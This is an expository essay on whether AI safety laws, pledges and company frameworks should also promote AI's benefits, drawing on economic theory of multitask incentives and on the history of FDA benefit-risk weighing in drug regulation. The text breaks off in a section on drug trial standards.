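# Promoting Benefits and Limiting Risks in the Same AI Governance Document

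## What it means for a safety document to promote benefits too

Governments and companies write laws, pledges and policies to limit the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and many of these documents also commit someone to delivering AI's benefits. In July 2023, for example, seven American AI companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments. The commitments were meant to manage the risks of AI, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

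Seven of the eight fit that purpose. The companies promised to red-team their models (have testers attack a system to find its flaws), share information about dangers, and guard their model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model. They also promised to reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities, mark AI-generated audio and images, publish the limitations of their systems, and study harms such as bias. The last promise in the full text of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* is to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems to help address society's greatest challenges". Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose ones. The challenges listed include climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats. Under the same promise, the companies agreed to support training for students and workers and to help citizens understand the technology.

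This eighth commitment fits oddly with the others, because a company keeps it by building and deploying more of the systems whose dangers the other seven address through testing, security, disclosure and research. Its wording is also looser. Red-teaming applies to every major public release of a new model more powerful than the company's current best, and a public report must accompany every significant one. The eighth commitment sets no quantity or date, so a company with a single cancer project could plausibly claim to have complied.

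A mixed instrument is a law, pledge, policy or agency charter that both promotes a technology's benefits and limits its risks. A safety-only instrument's sole stated aim is to limit risk. A benefit clause is any passage in a safety document that praises, requires or weighs benefits. People who write AI rules disagree about whether benefit clauses weaken the document's safety duties and give developers an excuse to neglect them, or make the rules better and more widely acceptable.

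### Voluntary commitments and company safety frameworks

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. The promise carries no penalty of its own, so its force comes mainly from publicity and the prospect of legislation if companies ignore it. The 2023 signatories said they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. Eight more companies signed later that year, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, as the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records.

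The practice continued after a change of president. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that the companies accepted: their own monitoring of their models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interpreted it as Washington formally adopting industry self-regulation, with a vague reference to laws that might follow.

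A company safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on severe risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. The developer typically names the capabilities it would consider dangerous, explains how it will look for them, and sets out the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic issued the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen organisations from several countries promised to publish their own frameworks.

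California has since required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, though each developer still writes its own. The requirement comes from Senate Bill 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, counts company frameworks among the foundations of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. A benefit clause that one company writes for itself could therefore influence what the law requires of its competitors.

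### Five forms of benefit clause

Benefit clauses take at least five forms, and one document may contain several of them.

- Praise in a preamble. Governments at the first international AI safety summit began their joint statement, which the UK government published in 2023 as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, with AI's "enormous global opportunities".
- A benefit duty in a list of safety duties. The companies that signed in Seoul repeated the eighth White House commitment almost word for word, again as the last item in a list of safety practices.
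- Benefit–risk weighing inside a release decision. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company undertakes to explain whether, and if so why, it believes that the risks it has identified "are justified by corresponding benefits".
- A promotional duty laid on the regulator. Until the mid-1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission had the task of both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety.
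- Benefits offered as payment for accepting limits. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and keep a right to civilian nuclear technology.

Praise is by far the easiest form of promotion to write, and it appears in binding law as well as in diplomacy. In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the Legislature credited AI with the potential for "a wide range of benefits for Californians". On its website, Anthropic (2026) likewise introduces its framework with the "transformative benefits" it expects from frontier models before turning to the risks.

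SB 53 also comes close to a dual mandate, which here means a legal duty on one agency both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety. The law creates a consortium called CalCompute to plan a public computing cluster that will foster research and innovation. But the consortium is part of the state's Government Operations Agency, while companies report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of the Governor of California (2025). The law therefore combines promotion with safety rules without making the office that receives incident reports responsible for promoting AI.

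### Why the forms differ in force

A preamble creates no duty by itself. A court or an official may consult it when an operative clause is ambiguous, and a legislature's praise for innovation might then decide a close question in the developer's favor. The praise has no effect when the clause is clear, so a California developer required to publish a safety framework must do so regardless of how favorably the legislature wrote about AI in the first section.

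Because a benefit duty requires work, it can compete with the safety duties for money, staff and management attention, but it need not affect the decision to release a model. In the Seoul commitments, for example, signatories agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. The benefit item allows no exception, so a company could not cite its work on climate change to justify crossing its own threshold. Signatories also pledged to report publicly on how they implement the numbered commitments on risk and accountability, but that pledge does not cover the list of practices that includes the benefit item.

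Weighing benefits against harms can change whether a developer may release a model. Let R be the expected harm from releasing the model, B the expected benefit, and L the greatest harm that the rule-makers will tolerate, all in the same units. Under a fixed limit, the developer may release the model only if R ≤ L, regardless of B. Under a pure weighing rule, the developer may release it whenever B > R, regardless of L. If L is 5 and a model has an expected harm of 8 and an expected benefit of 20, the fixed limit blocks the release but the weighing rule permits it. Weighing can also be stricter, since a model with an expected harm of 3 and an expected benefit of 1 meets the limit but fails the weighing test.

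Rule-makers can require both that risk stay within the limit (R ≤ L) and that benefit exceed risk (B > R). The limit is then a safety floor that no amount of benefit can override, and benefits are weighed against risks only for releases that meet it.

Real policies contain no such arithmetic, but changes in their wording can move them from one rule towards the other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". The 2026 version replaces that unconditional promise with the explanation of risks and benefits. Anthropic attributes the change to competition from developers who might not take the same precautions.

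Weighing benefits against risks can also go wrong by treating the risks as fixed. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes this criticism of the public debate in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of AI's risks depends on how developers build the systems and how societies govern them. The same applies to a single release. Suppose three more months of work on safeguards would cut the harm in the example from 8 to 2, and the delay would cut the benefit from 20 to 18. Releasing now would yield a net gain of 12, and waiting would yield 16. A rule that compares only B with R lets the developer release now. To get the better result, the rule has to make the developer compare the release with a safer version of it.

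A dual mandate has a more diffuse effect because it changes the decision-maker's aims. An agency that must help an industry grow may let that goal influence its budget, which hazards it studies, and how willing it is to shut a plant, without anyone writing down a comparison of benefits and risks. The mandate's influence is therefore harder to trace than that of a weighing rule, where an outsider can at least ask for the reasoning.

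Benefits offered in exchange for accepting limits work earlier, when a company or state is deciding whether to accept any limits at all. If the offer succeeds, the safety duty may exist because of the benefit clause. But someone must then deliver the benefits, which can mean spreading the technology that the agreement restricts. A party that feels cheated of its share can also cite that grievance when it stops complying.

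### How to recognise dilution and cover

Critics make two main objections to documents that both promote AI's benefits and limit its risks. Both objections need to be defined so that someone could check a document for the fault and find that it isn't there.

Dilution means that safety duties become weaker, slower or less well resourced because they are paired with an aim to promote benefits. Where it occurs, observers should see a developer or regulator lower its safety thresholds and accept risks that it would previously have refused. The number of safety staff would fall, or fail to keep up with the number of systems they have to examine. Rules and incident responses would come later than before, and similar violations would bring fewer inspections or smaller penalties. If these measures hold steady after a benefit clause is added, or if mixed and safety-only bodies in the same field perform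 alike on them, dilution is absent or too small to detect.

It is hard to establish the "because" in the definition. MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology, reports that the first declaration in the summit series that began at Bletchley concentrated heavily on safety, while the New Delhi declaration of February 2026 stressed industry-led voluntary measures and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk also observes that the newer framing matches positions the Trump administration had been advancing. A change in what governments wanted would explain the apparent dilution even if the hopeful opening paragraph written in 2023 had no effect. Similarly, Goodwin notes that California's SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. The veto is a more obvious reason for the milder text than the legislature's praise of AI.

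If nobody would have signed a stricter, safety-only document, the fair comparison for a mixed one is with having no document at all. By that comparison the mixed document is a gain, even though it may look weak beside the safety-only version.

Cover means that a developer uses benefit work or benefit language to excuse or hide weak work on risk. One sign is that the company completes the easy benefit items and leaves the costly safety items undone. This is easy to check with the White House commitments because they include both kinds of item in one list. A large AI company can support a medical research project at little cost and get good publicity for it, while a robust programme to detect insider threats is expensive and mostly out of public view. A company that did both would show no sign of cover, and neither would one that neglected everything, because it would have no benefit work to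 point to.

A lopsided record only suggests that a company is using benefits as an excuse, because it may have found some tasks easier than others. What its executives say when challenged about a risk is better evidence, and the other sign is that they cite benefits to justify the risk. If a framework requires the developer to weigh benefits, citing them is compliance. The developer is using them as cover when it offers them in place of an estimate of the harm or a safeguard it had promised to build.

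### Three positions

There are three views on whether a safety document should include benefit clauses. Some people want safety rules kept in separate documents because they expect a benefit aim to weaken the safety duties beside it or give developers an excuse not to meet them. Others reply that rule-makers decide better when they consider benefits and risks together, and that companies and states accept limits more readily when they also stand to gain. A third group takes a middle position and would include benefits but put safety first, with minimum safety requirements that prevent the gravest risks from being traded against benefits.

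## The case for keeping safety rules separate

People who want safety rules in separate documents can draw on four arguments from economics. These arguments were originally about national budgets, teachers' pay, government departments and company boards rather than AI, but all four concern what happens when one body has more than one aim.

### One instrument and two targets

In the early 1950s the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out when a government can reach its goals. A target is a value the government wants some quantity to take, such as an unemployment rate of 4%. An instrument is something the government can set directly, such as a tax rate. Tinbergen (1959) treated policy as a set of equations in which the targets are given and the instruments are the unknowns. His rule is that a government with several fixed targets needs at least as many independent instruments. Two taxes that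 always move prices and employment in the same ratio count as one instrument, because the second has no effect that the first couldn't produce alone. Tinbergen warned that a policy may be "inconsistent or contradictory" when the number of equations differs from the number of unknowns.

Suppose a government can set only t, the number of months a developer must test a model before release. Testing reduces the expected harm to 10 − 2t, but the delay reduces the expected benefit to 20 − t. The government wants a harm of 2 and a benefit of 18. No testing period achieves both, because reducing the harm to 2 takes four months, which reduces the benefit to 16. If the government can also pay for useful applications that add s to the benefit, it can meet both targets by requiring four months of testing and setting s at 2.

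If safety and benefits are different targets, an official who tries to meet both with a single decision will miss at least one. On this argument, the government should use the testing rule only for safety and promote benefits by other means, such as research grants.

But Tinbergen's rule concerns the number of instruments, and one document can contain several. California's SB 53, for example, has a publication duty to improve safety and a computing consortium to promote benefits. The rule also assumes exact targets. A government that would accept any harm up to 2 and any benefit of at least 15 could meet both targets with one instrument, by choosing a testing period of between four and five months. Tinbergen's argument is strongest against weighing benefits against risks in a release decision, where a single yes or no has to serve both aims, and weak against a law that pursues them in separate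 chapters.

### Work that is hard to notice

A law with separate chapters still needs people to carry it out, and their time is limited. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks. It opens with a proposal to pay American teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills that tests measure and to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. One teacher in South Carolina, seeking a better performance rating, had already given students the answers.

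The argument has three premises. A worker has limited attention, so spending time on one task makes it harder to spend time on another. The employer can measure some tasks better than others, and the worker responds to rewards. Rewarding the tasks that are easier to measure therefore draws attention away from the rest.

This can make it best to offer no performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder whose client can measure punctuality but not care, on a job that is worthless without care. The best contract pays a flat fee, because any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to attend only to the deadline. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work willingly, so the house still gets built. A builder who earns nothing extra for either punctuality or care will divide that work between them as the client asks.

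Officials who both promote and regulate AI face a similar choice. Suppose an official has 100 hours to divide between the two. Superiors notice each hour of promotion with probability 0.9 and each hour of safety work with probability 0.2, and they award one point of credit for every hour they notice. An official who spends p hours on promotion can expect a credit of

0.9p + 0.2(100 − p) = 20 + 0.7p.

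Every hour moved from safety to promotion adds 0.7 points. An even split earns 55 points and promotion alone earns 90, so an official who cares only about credit spends all 100 hours on promotion. Raising the credit for the safety work superiors notice doesn't change this until the credit reaches 4.5 points an hour (0.9 ÷ 0.2). At exactly 4.5, the two tasks earn equal credit, so the official loses nothing by following instructions about how to split the time. Above 4.5, the official spends all 100 hours on safety. Superiors could also make the tasks equal by cutting the credit for the promotion work they notice to two ninths of a point an hour. As Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it more or by rewarding competing tasks less.

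Real officials would rarely go to such extremes. If the credit for each task grew with the square root of the hours spent on it, so that early hours impressed superiors more than later ones, the official would give safety about 5 of the 100 hours. An official who cared about safety for its own sake would give it more.

Now suppose there are two officials with 100 hours each, and every noticed hour earns one point. If each handles both promotion and safety, they spend all 200 hours on promotion. If one of them has only safety work to do, that official can no longer earn credit by switching to promotion. Idleness earns nothing, so the official does the safety work even though each hour has only a 0.2 chance of earning credit. Together, the two officials now spend 100 of their 200 hours on safety, although their superiors are no better at noticing it.

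Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a similar conclusion in a model with many small tasks and two workers. The employer should make one person responsible for each task, and should put the hard-to-measure tasks in one job and the easy-to-measure tasks in the other. The hard-to-measure job should have weaker performance pay and a lighter load. They also expect employers to restrict other activities most tightly when the main work is hard to measure, which would be a reason to forbid a safety agency from promoting anything.

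Even when the two jobs are separate, the promoter's is more attractive, because the promoter can expect 90 points and the safety official 20. If both compete for the same senior post on points, the promoter will usually win, and ambitious people will avoid safety work. To avoid this, superiors would have to compare safety officials with each other, which is easier in an agency with its own career ladder.

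Safety work is harder to notice than promotion because it succeeds when accidents don't happen. A promoter can point to a new data center or a hospital that uses the software. A safety official can point to a year without a serious accident, but most years would have passed without one anyway. Suppose that diligent inspection cuts the yearly chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, a diligent inspectorate has a 90% chance of a clean record and a negligent one has an 82% chance, so a clean decade barely helps superiors tell them apart. Superiors can count inspections instead, but inspectors may then rush through them to raise the count. The burdens of safety work are much easier to see, since companies that have to wait for approval will complain.

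Government agencies often have no similar agency to be compared with, either. Tirole (1993) notes in *The Internal Organization of Government* that investors can judge General Motors' managers against Ford's, while a country's tax authority as a whole can be compared only with those of other countries.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence for the multitask theory from studies of electronics companies, which tended to use their own sales staff rather than independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. This fits their prediction that employers weaken sales incentives and restrict outside work when they cannot measure performance well. But evidence about how companies organise selling does not show that splitting a regulator makes anyone safer.

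The best objection is that the two tasks may help each other. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for this in the more general version of their model. When an employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best reward for task 1 depends on

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more work on each task. C₁₂ measures how much extra work on one task adds to the burden of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ measures how quickly task 2 becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for attention, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should reduce the reward for task 1, the visible task. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should increase that reward, because the worker will then do more of the hidden task as well. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their results on splitting jobs come from a simpler version that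 leaves out tasks that make each other easier. They add that an employer cannot always separate tasks, since a factory worker who produces goods can always trade care for speed.

Promoting AI's benefits and limiting its risks could well be complementary. Testing how well a model designs proteins may reveal both its medical uses and its ability to help make toxins, and two agencies would have to run the test twice or share the results. *Clarity or collaboration* (Carrigan, 2018) presents a formal model in which competing missions blur an agency's priorities, but one agency can still perform better than two because the tasks involved in those missions may need coordination.

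But the overlap has to be large to solve the problem in the 100-hour example. An hour of safety work earns the official 0.2 points directly, while an hour of promotion earns 0.9. The official would therefore choose safety work only if each hour of it also saved at least 47 minutes of promotion work. With less overlap, combining the tasks may save effort overall while the official still neglects safety.

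### Judging an agency with one mission

Most officials receive a fixed salary rather than bonuses, and they work partly to impress whoever might promote, re-elect or hire them. *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) applied this idea to government agencies with several missions.

Tirole had set out the basic reasoning in the earlier paper. Suppose an official's results equal talent multiplied by effort, and employers see only the results. If the official makes no effort on a task, even great talent produces nothing, so employers learn nothing from the results and ignore them, and the official has no reason to start trying. If employers expect effort, they treat good results as a sign of talent, and the official works to achieve them. Either pattern can sustain itself. Tirole compares this with students who can study mathematics or Latin. If universities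 select on mathematics grades, students neglect Latin. Their Latin grades are then a poor measure of their ability, so universities have a reason to keep ignoring them.

An agency that both promotes and regulates could settle into the same pattern, with outsiders watching its promotional work and officials neglecting the rest. It could also have what Tirole calls a fuzzy mission, where outsiders do not know which task an official is pursuing. After an accident, they cannot tell whether the official was bad at safety or was concentrating on promotion. The official therefore gets less blame for failure and, for the same reason, less credit for success. Dewatripont and colleagues conclude that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, that fuzzy missions weaken them further, and that specialisation strengthens them. They also conclude that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy.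 A safety-only agency would be easier to hold to account because it would have no other job to blame for a failure.

Separate agencies may also uncover more evidence. Tirole imagines an official who is asked to look for evidence on both sides of a question but is rewarded only if the government departs from the status quo. If each search succeeds 60% of the time, searching one side gives the official a 60% chance of changing the decision. Searching both sides lowers that chance to 48% (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), because finding evidence on both sides leaves the status quo in place. The official therefore skips the second search, which would add work and reduce the expected reward. Two officials who are each rewarded when their own side prevails will cover both sides between them, much as a prosecutor and a defence lawyer do. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, summarises this as advice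 against combining conflicting tasks in one job.

Advocates for a single goal have little reason to stop pushing for it. A safety official who is blamed for accidents but gets no credit when a medicine reaches patients sooner has an incentive to refuse too much. *Career Concerns, Inaction and Market Inefficiency* (Borenstein, Busse and Kellogg, 2012) studies this problem in utility regulation and explains that career concerns may lead people to avoid actions that are worthwhile on average but could end badly. For example, a model with an expected benefit of 20 and an expected harm of 3 would leave the public better off by 17, but an official judged only on harm gains nothing by approving it. An agency devoted to promotion would make the opposite mistake and approve too much.

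Each agency also has a reason to hide evidence that helps the other. In Tirole's example, an environment ministry that discovers that curbing pollution is costly has no incentive to disclose it. If one agency conceals what it knows and the other finds nothing, the government may keep the status quo for lack of evidence. Separation therefore requires a third body, such as a legislature or court, that can question both agencies and decide between them.

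Supporters of separate rules can reasonably reply that companies will complain about an overcautious regulator, so legislators will hear about that error early. Legislators may not hear about a lax regulator until there is an accident. A fixed limit on risk would also restrain an overcautious official if the law required the official to approve every model within it.

An agency responsible only for safety can still fall under the influence of the industry it regulates, which economists call capture. Tirole argues that capture is possible because officials know more than the politicians who supervise them and can choose what to pass on. An interest group has more influence when it gains from officials withholding information than when it loses. An AI developer with alarming test results would gain a great deal if officials withheld them, and officials who hope to work for that developer later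 have a further reason to do so. Removing an agency's duty to promote the industry takes away one reason to be lenient, but its officials still know more than their supervisors and may still want jobs in the industry.

Tirole's main remedy for regulatory capture is to limit officials' discretion with rules. This favors a fixed safety limit over weighing benefits against risks. A captured official can get a dangerous model past a fixed limit only by understating its harm, but under a weighing rule the official can also exaggerate its benefits.

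### Two objectives without a ranking

Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, argues against stakeholder theory, the view that company managers should serve employees, customers and communities as well as shareholders. He starts from the claim that it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension. A manager who has to trade one objective against another needs a common measure to tell which choice is better. Without one, the manager has no standard for choosing and the board has none for judging the choice, so managers can do as they like and cite whichever objective suits them.

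A company that has promised to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks might have to choose between releasing a model now, with an expected benefit of 15 and an expected harm of 6, and releasing a more restricted version, with a benefit of 10 and a harm of 3. A manager could defend the full release by citing its benefits or the restricted one by citing its lower risk, and nobody could show that either choice broke the promise. With a rule for weighing harm against benefit, people could tell which choice was wrong. If a unit of harm counted twice as much as a unit of benefit, the restricted version would score higher, 4 to 3. If they counted equally, the full release would score higher, 9 to 7.

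Managers can use one of two unranked objectives to justify a release only when there is a real trade-off between them. They could not justify a release with a benefit of 9 and a harm of 7, for example, because both alternatives would have a higher benefit and a lower harm. But cases with a real trade-off are where a safety rule is most needed to settle the decision.

The problem is the lack of weights, not the number of goals. Tirole argues that an agency could pursue several goals as effectively as a company pursues profit if someone specified how much each counted. This is hard in practice. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has to curb pollution at a reasonable cost to industry, and what is reasonable depends on technology, unemployment and the weather. Rule-makers who cannot agree on weights could rank the goals and put safety first, but Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects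 of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that ranking can lead agencies to neglect the lower goals.

A safety-only document also needs weights or a ranking if it covers more than one danger. For example, restricting access to a model that finds software flaws might keep it from attackers, but also from the people trying to fix those flaws, so a developer could defend either restricting or allowing access as the safe choice.

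Jensen recommends total market value, not safety, as a company's single objective. He believes this serves society best when there are no monopolies or externalities (effects on people outside a transaction). An AI disaster would largely harm outsiders, so the condition about externalities is not met. His argument is consistent with companies pursuing market value while governments limit the harm to everyone else. This gives governments a reason to write separate safety laws, but it gives a company little reason to leave benefits out of its own safety framework.

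## The case for joining benefits and risks

An official judged only on accidents has reason to refuse too much. People who favor addressing benefits and risks in the same document think this is a serious fault in safety-only bodies, because a refusal can itself cause deaths. They also argue that nobody can judge whether a risk is acceptable without knowing what people gain by taking it. Much of their evidence comes from medicine, where regulators have compared benefits with risks for decades and economists have tried to measure the results.

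### Two kinds of error

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work (a Type I error) or by rejecting one that does (a Type II error). If the evidence stays the same, a stricter standard makes the first error rarer and the second more common. A regulator who rejected every drug would never approve a harmful one, but patients would get no new treatments.

Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) explained why politicians worry mainly about approving harmful drugs. Newspapers can print pictures of the victims, families can testify, and critics can blame a particular decision, but when a good drug arrives late, hardly anyone can tell which of the dead it would have saved. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) places the people who died waiting in an "invisible graveyard". The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate hearing in 1973 that drug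 policy always means "choosing one set of deaths and suffering and illness and cost against another".

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell, felt this pressure from Congress. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, testified in 1974 that there had been too many hearings criticising approvals in the previous ten years to count. He could not find a single hearing in the agency's history that had investigated a failure to approve a drug. FDA employees told Seidman about one official who distrusted drug companies, thought there were already enough drugs, and had the power to block heart medicines. The agency approved no new heart medicines between 1968 and 1972.

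FDA managers then reassigned some of the most suspicious reviewers, and approvals resumed. Associates of the consumer advocate Ralph Nader saw this as a surrender to industry. Eleven FDA scientists complained that their superiors always backed them when they recommended a drug but harassed them when they questioned one. A government inquiry reported in 1977 that managers had used improper and sometimes unlawful methods. It found that they did so because they themselves wanted faster approvals, not because industry controlled them. The episode gives some support to both sides, since attention to missing benefits restarted stalled approvals but also led managers to sideline people whose job was to look for risks.

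Blocking a product can also push people towards something worse. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), the paper the blog post discusses, points out that patients who cannot get a new treatment use substitutes, some of which are untested and outside the FDA's control. Similarly, people who cannot use a carefully tested AI model may turn to one from a less careful developer.

When companies complain to legislators about an overcautious regulator, the dispute is over products they already have. Nobody lobbies for a medicine that no company developed because testing it would have cost too much, and critics of nuclear licensing make a similar point about power plants that utilities never built. On this view, the regulator should have to record the benefits of approval alongside the risks, so that it must justify refusals as well as approvals.

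The visibility of victims can also work against caution. Seidman notes that people will spend almost unlimited sums to rescue a trapped miner but comparatively little on making mines safer. If an AI model slightly increased fraud against millions of people, few victims could trace their losses to it, while its users would notice at once if a regulator withdrew it. The regulator would then be more likely to neglect the harm than the benefits.

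### What a risk buys

Between 1938 and 1962, American law required drug companies to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. The FDA found that it could not apply this law without considering benefits. In 1964 Commissioner Larrick explained that, under the dictionary definition of safety, the agency would have had to remove nitroglycerin and insulin from the market, since both can do serious harm. It therefore announced that, for lifesaving drugs, it would consider whether a drug worked when deciding whether it was safe.

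Thalidomide also shows that the acceptable level of risk depends on the benefit. It was a sedative that caused severe birth defects when women took it early in pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept it off the American market because the evidence for its safety was inadequate. An FDA lawyer later told Seidman that if thalidomide cured leukemia, it would be on sale. The danger to an unborn child would be just as great, but the drug would be saving patients' lives rather than helping them sleep.

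A fixed limit on risk is hard to justify without mentioning benefits. A limit of zero would ban every drug. Any higher limit needs a reason, and the obvious one is that people gain something worth the risk. Supporters of separate rules can reply that a legislature should consider benefits once, when it sets the limit, and then leave them out of individual decisions. That would work badly for drugs, because a limit suited to headache pills would block most cancer drugs, and one suited to cancer drugs would allow dangerous headache pills. But it could work where the tolerable risk is about the same for every product.

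### How the FDA weighs a drug

After thalidomide, Congress amended the law in 1962 to require proof that a new drug works, in addition to proof that it is safe. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains how the agency now combines the two. Because every drug can cause harm, a company shows that its drug is safe by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks for the people who will take it.

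Suppose a company applies to sell a drug for a fatal lung disease, and the drug damages the liver of one patient in fifty. FDA reviewers would go through the case in five steps:

1. They describe the condition, including how many people have it, how it progresses and what patients find hardest to bear.
2. They examine the current treatments, and ask how well these work and which patients cannot take them.
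3. They assess the benefit in the company's trials. A drug that adds a year of life counts for more than one that only improves a laboratory reading, and reviewers consider how long the effect lasts and how certain it is.
4. They assess the risk and the ways of managing it. Here they would want to know whether the liver damage is reversible, and whether regular blood tests would catch it in time.
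5. They reach an overall conclusion about whether the benefits outweigh the risks, given the severity of the disease and the lack of alternatives.

At each of the first four steps, reviewers write down the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in another. They do not calculate a total score. The FDA accepts more risk when patients have no other treatment, and less when safer treatments exist or when healthy people will take the drug to prevent a disease. It would probably accept the liver damage in this example, but not if the drug treated hay fever.

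Reviewers also look for ways to improve the balance, such as approving a lower dose, restricting the drug to patients who gain most from it, or requiring a further study after it goes on sale. Without this step, simple weighing rules can let a developer release a product without comparing it with a safer version.

Considering benefits can make the FDA stricter as well. A company must provide substantial evidence that its drug works, so the FDA will reject even a fairly harmless drug if it has no proven effect. The FDA may accept smaller trials for a rare and serious disease, but it still requires substantial evidence. It will also reject a drug that would do more harm than good overall, even if some patients want to take the risk.

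None of the five steps covers the manufacturer's profits or the growth of the drug industry. A reviewer can give full weight to a patient's extra year of life without considering whether the company profits. The FDA's procedure therefore weighs benefits and risks without a dual mandate, so arguments against making one agency promote an industry do not automatically apply to it.

### Did drug regulation become too cautious?

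Even a regulator that weighs benefits may give them too little weight. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the harm done by the 1962 amendments. He used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs had responded to demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then predicted how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the amendments, and treated the shortfall as their effect. By Mulligan's account, Peltzman found that the amendments had cut new drugs from 41 a year to 16. American introductions of new drugs also fell by 54% relative to British ones.

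The loss would not matter if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that sales of a useless drug would fall after its launch as doctors gradually abandoned it. New drugs had kept their sales about as well before 1962 as they did afterwards, so he concluded that few of the earlier ones had been useless. He estimated that the amendments saved consumers about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but cost them $300–400 million through fewer drugs and less information and another $50 million through weaker competition. The net loss of $250–350 million was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions.

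FDA officials and senators attacked these findings at the 1973 hearings. The officials said that the decline had begun before 1962, that the number of important new drugs had stayed steady, and that nobody could put a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans lacked, and Peltzman declined because he was not a pharmacologist. Nelson's better objection was that steady sales do not prove that a drug works if doctors choose poorly, and he pointed to one drug that doctors often prescribed even though most experts thought they should hardly use it at all.

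Peltzman had also blamed the amendments for the whole shortfall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, listed other possible causes. Researchers might have used up the easiest discoveries, thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more careful, and advances in science might have led companies to run more safety tests anyway. To separate these causes from the effect of regulation, the paper compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

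Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If other causes account for the British decline and had the same effect in America, regulation roughly doubled the cost of developing a new American drug. More detailed estimates are that regulation multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, accounting for over a third of the total increase. Britain had tightened its own rules somewhat in 1963, so the comparison probably understates the effect. Grabowski and colleagues confirm that the amendments discouraged new drugs, but not that they caused the whole decline. The higher cost per drug does not prove that patients were worse off, since the extra testing may have protected them.

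William Wardell, a pharmacologist, supplied the medical detail that Peltzman lacked. He compared the drugs introduced in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971 and concluded that the United States had lost more than it gained by being cautious. Two heart drugs sold only in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol, suited some patients with asthma who could not tolerate the American alternative. In 1974 the head of the FDA's Bureau of Drugs withdrew the agency's earlier claim that Americans were missing nothing and accepted that some foreign drugs offered modest gains. But Seidman records that doctors discovered other side effects of the two heart drugs after they went on sale in Britain.

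Later evidence on the speed of review supports the same conclusion. Under a 1992 law, the FDA collects fees from drug companies in exchange for meeting performance goals when it reviews their applications. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimate in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that faster access to drugs under this system was worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimate that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons cost at most about 56,000 years of life, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the gain. However, the gain is an economic value that they converted into years of life, and the loss leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on sale. Because the law concerned the speed of reviews, the study is better evidence against delay than against high standards.

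### How strict should a drug trial be?

A different approach is to work out the best standard for each disease. In a typical trial, half the patients take the new drug and half take a placebo or an existing treatment. The drug passes if its patients do better by more than a set margin. Regulators usually want that margin large enough that a useless drug would pass by luck only 2.5% of the time, whatever the disease.

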